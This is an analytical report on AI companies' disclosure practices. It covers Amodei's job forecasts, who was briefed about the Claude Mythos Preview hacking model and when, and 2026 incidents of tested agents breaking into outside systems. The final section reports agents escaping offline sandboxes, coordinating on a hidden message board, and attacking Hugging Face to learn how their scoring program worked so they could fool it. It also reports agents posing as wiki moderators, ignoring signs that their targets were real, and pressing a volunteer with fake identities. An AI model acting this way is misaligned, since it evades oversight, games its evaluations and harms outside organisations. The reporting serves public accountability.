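Days before the May 2025 interview, Anthropic had released Claude 4, and Amodei spent the day of the interview on stage promoting its abilities. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* pointed out that he was also a salesman and had cited no research for the 50% figure. A prediction that software will soon do half the work of junior staff gives employers a reason to buy the software and suggests an enormous market to investors.

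CNN also asked the labour economist Aaron Sojourner about a scenario Amodei had described, in which the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. Sojourner said it would take a jump of about 30% in labour productivity, the amount produced per hour of work. His figure is easy to reproduce. US unemployment was 4.2% in May 2025, so 95.8% of the labour force had work. If output rises by 10% while that share falls to 80%, output per worker must rise by a factor of

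1.10 ÷ (0.80 / 0.958) ≈ 1.32

This assumes that everything happens in one year. Over five years of 10% annual growth, productivity would have to rise by about 14% a year. Sojourner gave a figure of 2–3% for the 1980s and 1990s, when offices adopted computers. The scenario is possible only if AI's effect on the economy differs greatly from that of computers. Amodei believes it does but gave no data to support this.

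Those who think Amodei is sincere can reply that his warnings would be strange marketing, because they invite taxes, regulation and public anger. In the interview he suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn whenever someone uses a model, and said it was "obviously" not in his economic interest. Some of the public is already angry. KESQ's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) reported that graduates booed commencement speakers who promoted AI that year. Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An AI jobs crisis we didn’t see coming* that by March 2026 technology and finance companies were rushing to get ahead of a backlash. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* noted that CNBC's sources expected Anthropic to discuss the public's hostility to AI in its prospectus, the document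 that describes the company to investors.

The reply is weaker than it looks because a tax on every AI company would not put Anthropic behind its rivals, and supporting one carries little risk for the company until Congress is about to pass it. A warning that frightens most people can also appeal to customers and investors.

Private records would be better evidence of sincerity. The old Slack discussion predates Anthropic, which suggests that Amodei's general worry is genuine, but it doesn't support his numbers. Anthropic's internal sales projections and hiring plans would be more useful. If they showed that Anthropic expected its customers to stop hiring junior staff soon, and expected to do the same itself, the public forecast would look sincere. Internal documents of this kind became public at OpenAI mostly because Musk sued.

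A company can be sued for misleading investors, so its prospectus is another place to look for warnings about job losses. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned of economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This is far vaguer than the warning about half of all entry-level jobs, but lawyers prefer vague warnings whatever their clients believe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing included little about risks to people other than investors.

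Anthropic has also published findings that don't support its chief executive's case. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his main finding, that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. These findings are hard to see as part of a coordinated campaign to frighten people. Two months later, though, Anthropic set out three levels of possible disruption, and the headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) was the loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years.

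Even proof that Amodei means what he says would not make him right, and a forecast that helps sales could still come true.

### The employment data so far

Amodei's range runs from May 2026, which has passed, to May 2030. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

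The low rate partly reflects a shrinking workforce. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people in a year. Economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration as possible reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Its figures can be used to check whether the smaller workforce could be hiding the rise in unemployment that Amodei predicted.

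| Who counts as unemployed, November 2026 | Unemployed (millions) | Labour force (millions) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official definition | 6.9 | 170.5 | 4.0% |
| Official, plus the 1.04 million by which the labour force shrank | 7.9 | 171.5 | 4.6% |
| Official, plus everyone outside the labour force who wants a job | 12.4 | 176.0 | 7.0% |
| Low end of Amodei's forecast | 17.1 | 170.5 | 10% |

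The broadest measure of unemployment is well below 10%, and it is always far above the official rate, even in good years. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job also fell in November.

Hiring looks worse than unemployment. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected 90,000 new ones, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. Employment in finance, one of the industries Amodei named, has fallen by 129,000 since peaking in May 2025, the month of his interview, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). The timing is probably a coincidence, since few banks could have replaced staff with AI that quickly.

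The best evidence for Amodei's warning concerns young workers. IYF's *Meeting the AI Workforce Challenge* (2025) summarises a study of the payroll records of millions of Americans by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University. Employment of people aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced people in the same jobs held steady or grew. Anthropic's researchers reported weaker evidence in March 2026. They saw no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations since late 2022, but some signs of slower hiring at ages 22–25, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ việc làm*. However, openings for software engineers, whose work AI does unusually well, were up 18% from a year earlier on the job site Indeed in spring 2026, while all openings were down 4.3%.

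In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that retrains workers, estimated that the US was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. They extended the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, add that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed.

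The gap between employment and its earlier trend does not show what caused it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The starting date, April 2023, supports their caution, because GPT-4 was then a month old and few companies had built it into their work. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It launched with more than $500 million to prepare workers for AI (Fortune, 2026), and its backers include Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation (Axios, *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push*, 2026). Even if AI caused the whole gap and all 1.5 million people were looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.9%.

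The other half of Amodei's forecast is harder to test, because he didn't define an entry-level white-collar job and the government doesn't count them separately. AI could also eliminate a few million office jobs while the unemployment rate stayed low. Researchers at Georgetown University expect more than 18 million college-educated Americans to leave the workforce between 2024 and 2032 and fewer than 14 million to join it, KESQ reports, which would leave employers 4.6 million workers short. But some of the vacancies would be in nursing, and a graduate who trained for a bank can't simply take one.

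## Claude Mythos Preview and the private briefings of April 2026

Amodei's warnings about jobs were forecasts, and outsiders could not check their basis. In early 2026 Anthropic had private knowledge that was easier to test. Its staff were using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could break into the software most of the world's computers run on. Over the next six weeks, customers, federal officials, technology executives and bankers heard about it. Enough dates are now public to work out roughly when each group did.

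### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended, such as crash the computer or take it over. An exploit is a working attack that uses the mistake. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take skilled people a long time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team gave the model a program and a short request to find a vulnerability, then left it to work. The model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working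 one the next morning.

The team also repeated an earlier experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from specific training, so other companies could expect their own models to acquire it.

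Anthropic sells the model, so independent tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The institute credited the model with exploiting systems with "weak security posture" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's. In American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks*, Nitin Raina, head of information security at the consultancy Thoughtworks, called it "a product launch, not a singular event". He expected many more such models, which is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique but not that it was dangerous.

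Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from general release largely because attackers could use the same skills as defenders, and that its own safety policy did not require this. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, gave the government more of the credit, telling Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "figured everything out". But a draft announcement that leaked in March already included a plan for a cautious release to defenders, so the idea was probably Anthropic's. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release, so Anthropic had less to lose by holding it back.

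### Who heard, and when

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues cite the next six weeks as an example of the internal use that new laws require companies to report on.

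On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Anthropic wrote that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", but it has not said exactly when they got it. The 11 outside partners it named included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

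By then the public had known about the model for 12 days, because Anthropic had mistakenly left a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could search. Its publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the model's name on 26 March, along with the draft's warning that the model was far ahead of any other AI in hacking ability. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that "early access customers" were testing it. The next day, worries about the model drove down the shares of cybersecurity companies, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*.

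Axios reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials, but nobody has published the date of the first warning. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials "prior to any external release", as quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. If "external release" includes early customers' access, Anthropic briefed them before 26 March. If it means only the launch on 7 April, some customers may have been using the model before the government knew of it.

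About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks took part, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relied on a CNBC report. heise online also lists Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, among the participants. The call became public on 10 April.

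| Who | Date in 2026 | Days after internal use began | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | 0 | 42 |
| Early customers | 26 March or earlier | 30 or fewer | 12 or more |
| The public, through the leak | 26 March | 30 | 12 |
| Federal officials | 29 March or earlier | 33 or fewer | 9 or more |
| Technology chiefs on the call | about 31 March | about 35 | about 7 |
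| Bank chiefs at the Treasury | 7 April, 8 a.m. | 42 | less than 1 |
| The public, through the announcement | 7 April | 42 | 0 |

The dates for the technology and bank chiefs show when officials briefed them. Several probably knew sooner, because their companies were Glasswing partners or they had read the news.

Anthropic's planned disclosure lag was therefore at least 42 days, and the leak cut it to 30. The lag for the hacking ability alone was probably shorter. Carlini and colleagues described about a month of security testing, which would imply a lag of roughly 31 days to the announcement and 19 to the leak. Fortune readers could have known the essential fact before Bessent and Vance held their call. The leak did not reveal which companies had the model or what officials were planning to do about it.

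### Telling those who can fix a flaw first

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, security researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publish it only after a fix is out or a deadline has passed. The deadline stops a company from using secrecy to avoid repairing its product.

Anthropic adapted this practice to a model that finds thousands of flaws. Another copy of the model checks each report, and human experts confirm the most serious ones before Anthropic sends them, so that maintainers don't receive too many false alarms. Anthropic promised to publish details no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting a flaw, which meant by 20 August for any flaw reported by 7 April.

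In the meantime, Anthropic published *cryptographic hashes* of some of the reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document changes the code. When a full report appears, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had the report in April. Outsiders needed some assurance because, when Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and the company could describe only a handful.

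Coordinated disclosure justifies keeping those details secret and giving the model first to companies such as Microsoft and Apple, since a single repair to their software protects everyone who installs it. The choice of partners still had commercial consequences. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got a head start over smaller security firms. An impartial body might also have picked these four, because many others depend on systems they maintain, but Anthropic made the choice itself. The company suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over such work.

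Coordinated disclosure is a poorer guide to when the public should hear that such a model exists. News that AI can break into every major browser doesn't show anyone how to do it, but a hospital that hears the news can install overdue updates and test its backups. Anthropic had a reason to wait a few weeks, because an early announcement would have alerted spies and rivals before the partners had started work. The leak removed most of that reason. Coordinated disclosure also relies on flaws eventually being fixed so that the secrecy can end, and nobody can patch a model's ability to find flaws. Anthropic promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days but set no date for wider access.

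Banks mostly install patches that other companies write, so under ordinary coordinated disclosure they would hear about a flaw when everyone else did. Officials had a different reason to warn them early: an attack on one very large bank could spread through the financial system.

### The meeting at the Treasury

On the morning of 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several large banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named five banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. American Banker reported that the meeting took place at the White House with Anthropic executives present. However, the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026) puts it at the Treasury from 8:00 to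 8:30, and lists those five banks plus BNY and State Street, but nobody from Anthropic.

Powell also spoke to BNY's chief executive the evening before and to the head of PNC, another large bank, later that morning. The calendar lists no subject for the calls or the meeting, so a reader would have had no reason to connect them with AI.

The public learned the meeting's subject on 9 April, when Bloomberg reported it, citing anonymous sources. The Treasury confirmed it the next day in an email to PYMNTS and said it planned more such meetings. Hassett said on television that Bessent had wanted to make sure the bankers "were aware" of the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

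Bessent played down the meeting. In a 13 April interview published in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), he called the coverage "overdramatized" and said the chief executives had happened to be in town. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* reports that they were in Washington for a board meeting of their lobby group, the Financial Services Forum. A person familiar with the meeting with Bessent told American Banker that it was a last-minute addition to their calendars but that nobody had rushed to Washington for it. Bessent also said in the interview that cyberattacks had become more likely and more severe, which suggests the meeting was more than a casual chat.

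The meeting stayed secret for only two days, and Anthropic published most of what it knew about the model on the day of the meeting. But neither the Treasury nor the Fed has published what it told the bankers about their banks' exposure or what it asked them to do. Citing Bloomberg, heise online reports that the government asked banks to use Mythos to search for flaws. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* lists Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among those with access.

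A respectable reason to hold such a meeting in private is that a public warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair might itself weaken confidence in banks. The analyst Jaret Seiberg told American Banker that an attack could threaten the whole system if it shattered that confidence, although he did not think a crisis was imminent. Mass panic is rare in disasters, but bank runs are different because a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to do so first.

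### Shah's proposal for documented briefings

But meetings can be private and still leave a written record. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, made this argument in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He wrote that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. This is slightly overstated, given the calendar and the Treasury's email, and officials may have kept private notes. But his main point holds, because no public document records what the bankers heard.

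Suppose that hackers later break into one of these banks. Shah sees three ways in which the warning could end up in court.

Shareholders could sue the directors. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect a board to have a system for learning of serious risks and to act on clear warning signs. No court has decided whether a private warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair is such a sign. A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to describe material cyber risks and how they oversee them, so investors could also claim that the bank misled them.

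Shah's remaining example is the Federal Trade Commission Act, under which a company's security can be unlawful if it is unreasonable given what the company knew. This is his weakest example, because the Act exempts banks from the commission's enforcement and leaves that job to bank regulators. He adds that private plaintiffs could borrow the same standard.

In each case the missing record could hurt either side, because a bank could not prove that the warning was too vague to act on and its opponents could not prove that it was specific. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, had said in American Banker that officials were "legally documenting that, 'You were told.'" Marlin has a commercial interest in such warnings, and the officials seem not to have documented this one.

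Shah wants the Treasury, the bank regulators and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect critical services from hackers, to issue joint guidance with four parts:

1. It would describe the conditions that call for a meeting, such as credible evidence that a model far exceeds earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws in software that banks use.
2. It would specify who must attend, including the heads of systemically important banks and of major energy and healthcare organisations.
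3. The agencies would have to send everyone who attended a written summary by a deadline.
4. Those organisations would have to pass the summary to their board's risk committee, record their response and include the findings in their regular risk assessments.

He expects the agencies to object that written records can be demanded in a lawsuit, that banks will treat them as precedents and that they limit what regulators can do later. He answers that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of the meeting, which the agencies can neither see nor correct. This is a good answer to the worry about precedent but a weaker one on candour, since officials who expect a judge to read the summary may say less in the room or make more phone calls instead. The studies of the Fed's transcripts found both benefits and drawbacks when officials knew that others would read their words.

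Shah's remedy would inform directors, lawyers and perhaps judges, but not the public, and he doesn't claim otherwise. The summary could stay confidential under the legal privilege that protects bank examinations. A bank's customers, and small banks outside the required categories, would know as little as before. The Fed already publishes the date, place and guest list of its chair's meetings, and it could add a line giving the subject, which would help without exposing anything sensitive.

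### Who was left waiting

Small banks were the first to complain. By 15 April the ICBA (2026), which represents US community banks, was approaching Glasswing members to make sure its own members' views were considered. An article in American Banker argued that about 50 organisations could not represent a financial system that also includes credit unions, regional banks and payment companies. A Fed vice chair later acknowledged that banks of all sizes were concerned about access, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Powell met the Fed's advisory council of community banks on 9 April, but his calendar does not show whether they discussed Mythos.

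How much a small bank lost is less clear. It runs mostly on other companies' software, so it benefits when Microsoft or its payments supplier repairs a flaw, even if it never uses the model itself. Its bigger disadvantage is that it has few staff to install the repairs and may be slow to do so. An earlier public warning would have helped with that more than access to the model would have.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought officials had done too little for banks in general. In a 3 June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she told Bessent that he had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and requested access to the model, while he continued to loosen bank supervision. She gave him until 16 June to answer questions about what the Treasury had done. She cited Bloomberg's reporting for her account of the Treasury's response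 to Mythos.

Hospitals and water companies were at greater risk, because many run old systems with few security staff. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that the model could be especially useful to these under-resourced services. Anthropic had briefed CISA, which would normally pass warnings on to them. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CISA still had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement, although the National Security Agency was using it and the Commerce Department's testing centre reportedly was too. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's cybersecurity officials issued on 28 April, relied partly on an account by Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies with early access.

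Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos by mid-April, while the European Union was still talking to Anthropic. Finance ministers and central bankers arrived in Washington for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings expecting to discuss the Middle East, but they spent much of the week on Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive said on 16 April that British banks would get the model within a week. The banks were still waiting at the end of May, according to GARP.

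Christian Sewing, head of Deutsche Bank, which was among those waiting, said that "everyone is trying to gain access" but that it was right to restrict access for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

Under coordinated disclosure, the people who maintain free software should hear about flaws in their own programs before almost anyone else, but they then have to fix them, often as unpaid volunteers. Anthropic let maintainers apply for access to the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them.

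That post, on 2 June, announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, which Anthropic admitted had not been well represented at first. Tearsheet reported that Fifth Third, a regional US bank, had received an invitation. Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

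A week later Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government ordered it to restrict both to US citizens. According to Paganini's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut them down for everyone, including users in allied countries. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Access returned on 1 July, according to the AI company Multimodal. On 6 October, six months after Mythos Preview launched, Anthropic opened three levels of access to its most capable models, and security teams could apply without waiting for an invitation to Glasswing.

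## AI agents that broke into outside systems, and when the public was told

Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do weeks before the public heard of the model. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI took a week to realise that models it was testing had broken into another company. The models were working as *agents*, which means they used software tools to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also said that agents they were testing had acted against real organisations. Several of these events became public late because nobody had noticed them, but in at least one case OpenAI had probably known for months.

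### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the early dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software to OpenAI's test machines. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet from machines that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. A team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access at around that time.

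On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Security staff then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff rebuilt the service and tightened access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although their colleagues had seen it in May. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

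The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its products so that the results would show everything the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Stuck agents began looking for help on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that OpenAI had just released to the public, did some of it.

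Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network led to an investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders had taken the same credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

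The announcement was quick but incomplete. In "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI did not mention the alert on 27 June or what a team had seen in May. It called the findings preliminary, and its investigators may not yet have connected the earlier events to the break-in.

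### What emerged from August to October

OpenAI added on 28 July that its agents had also used accounts on four other services, which it did not name. A day later, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) identified one of the companies involved as Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The public learned of the message board on 5 August, 71 days after the internal team had seen it, when OpenAI staff described it at the Black Hat security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Another three weeks later, the technical report revealed the decision to let the test continue after the June alert. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

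OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises checking part of the story. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text points out. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The usual explanation had been that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but the agents had already found a way to produce answers without doing the tasks.

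The researchers' access was valuable, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July. The warnings in May and June, and most of what other investigators found in September, were therefore outside the scope of their review.

On 4 September, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, four other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki. The agents had posted more than 18,000 times, posed as moderators and exchanged tips on cheating at their tasks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times*. Five days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described similar traces on other sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. Investigators' highest count of these additional sites was 23.

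The Australian government announced on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of an agency holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). Also on 23 September, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported attacks on more Australian sites and on a US university's digital library. It had strong evidence of such activity going back to March and weaker evidence from November 2025. It also found signs that the activity had continued until at least 16 September, four weeks after OpenAI announced stricter controls. On 1 October the forensics company Asymmetric Security listed 55 websites that the agents had targeted since March, according to *OpenAI software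 attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026).

These events vary widely in seriousness, and "hacking" is a poor description of some. Most of the data from the 55 sites was already public. Reuters compared the posting on wikis to spam. The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* reports that AI agents collected public data at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and shared it on a forum. The Australian case looks worse because the government said the agents had read non-public information and could have written to the agency's file servers, although The Indian Express describes the data as non-sensitive. The Hugging Face case is still the most severe that OpenAI has acknowledged.

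### Companies that did not tell and companies that did not know

When months pass between an incident and the news of it, an outsider may assume that the company hid it. The company may instead have had no idea. Adding the date of the event (E) to the dates when insiders knew (I) and when the public could find out (P) separates the two:

P − E = (I − E) + (P − I)

The Hugging Face break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI's role in it became public 10 days later. That role went undetected for 9 days and undisclosed for 1 more, so almost the whole delay came from poor monitoring.

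| Incident | Event (2026) | Detected by those running the agents | Disclosed | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | from May | June, researchers think; OpenAI has given no date | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare data | June | by 10 September; exact date not public | 23 September | Australian government |
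| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | after 21 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | after 30 July | 9 September | Anthropic |
| AISI: 19 actions during a test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI |

The wiki is the clearest example of a company that probably knew about an incident and did not tell the public. The researchers noticed that internet addresses associated with OpenAI had visited the site in June and that the agents' posts fell off sharply afterwards. The visits alone prove little, because the agents' own traffic also led back to OpenAI. OpenAI's response is better evidence, because the company wrote that it had "considered the wiki incident to be an instance of misalignment" like others in its safety reports, which implies that someone there had already looked at it. If OpenAI did find out in June, the public was told between 66 and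 95 days later.

In the Australian case, at least 72 days passed before OpenAI told the government. Without the date when OpenAI found out, outsiders can't tell how long it knew before it told the government.

OpenAI staff knew on 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages on the message board, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what their colleagues had seen. The company did not recognize the danger to other companies until 20 July. It could therefore truthfully say that it disclosed the incident a day after discovering it, even though it had known for weeks that something was wrong.

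Anthropic's staff did not know that Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic wrote, led it to search 141,006 of its past test runs for similar events. It found three, or about one run in 47,000. All three involved tests run with Irregular, an outside company, whose supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest dated from April, according to The State of AI, so it went undetected for at least 82 days. Anthropic told the public about the events within nine days of finding them.

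Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how the three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal prototype stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

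That assessment, published on 9 September, also disclosed a fourth incident. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to real systems in January, more than seven months earlier, and Anthropic's first review had missed it.

Not knowing about the three earlier incidents is only a partial excuse for disclosing them late. The evidence had been in test records since the spring, and Anthropic's staff found it within nine days of having a reason to look. The disclosure lag also makes companies that monitor badly look better, because a company that never searches its records has nothing to disclose, and a legal deadline that runs from discovery never starts.

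AISI was faster than either company. It had run a security challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. On the morning of 28 July its monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, all since 25 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

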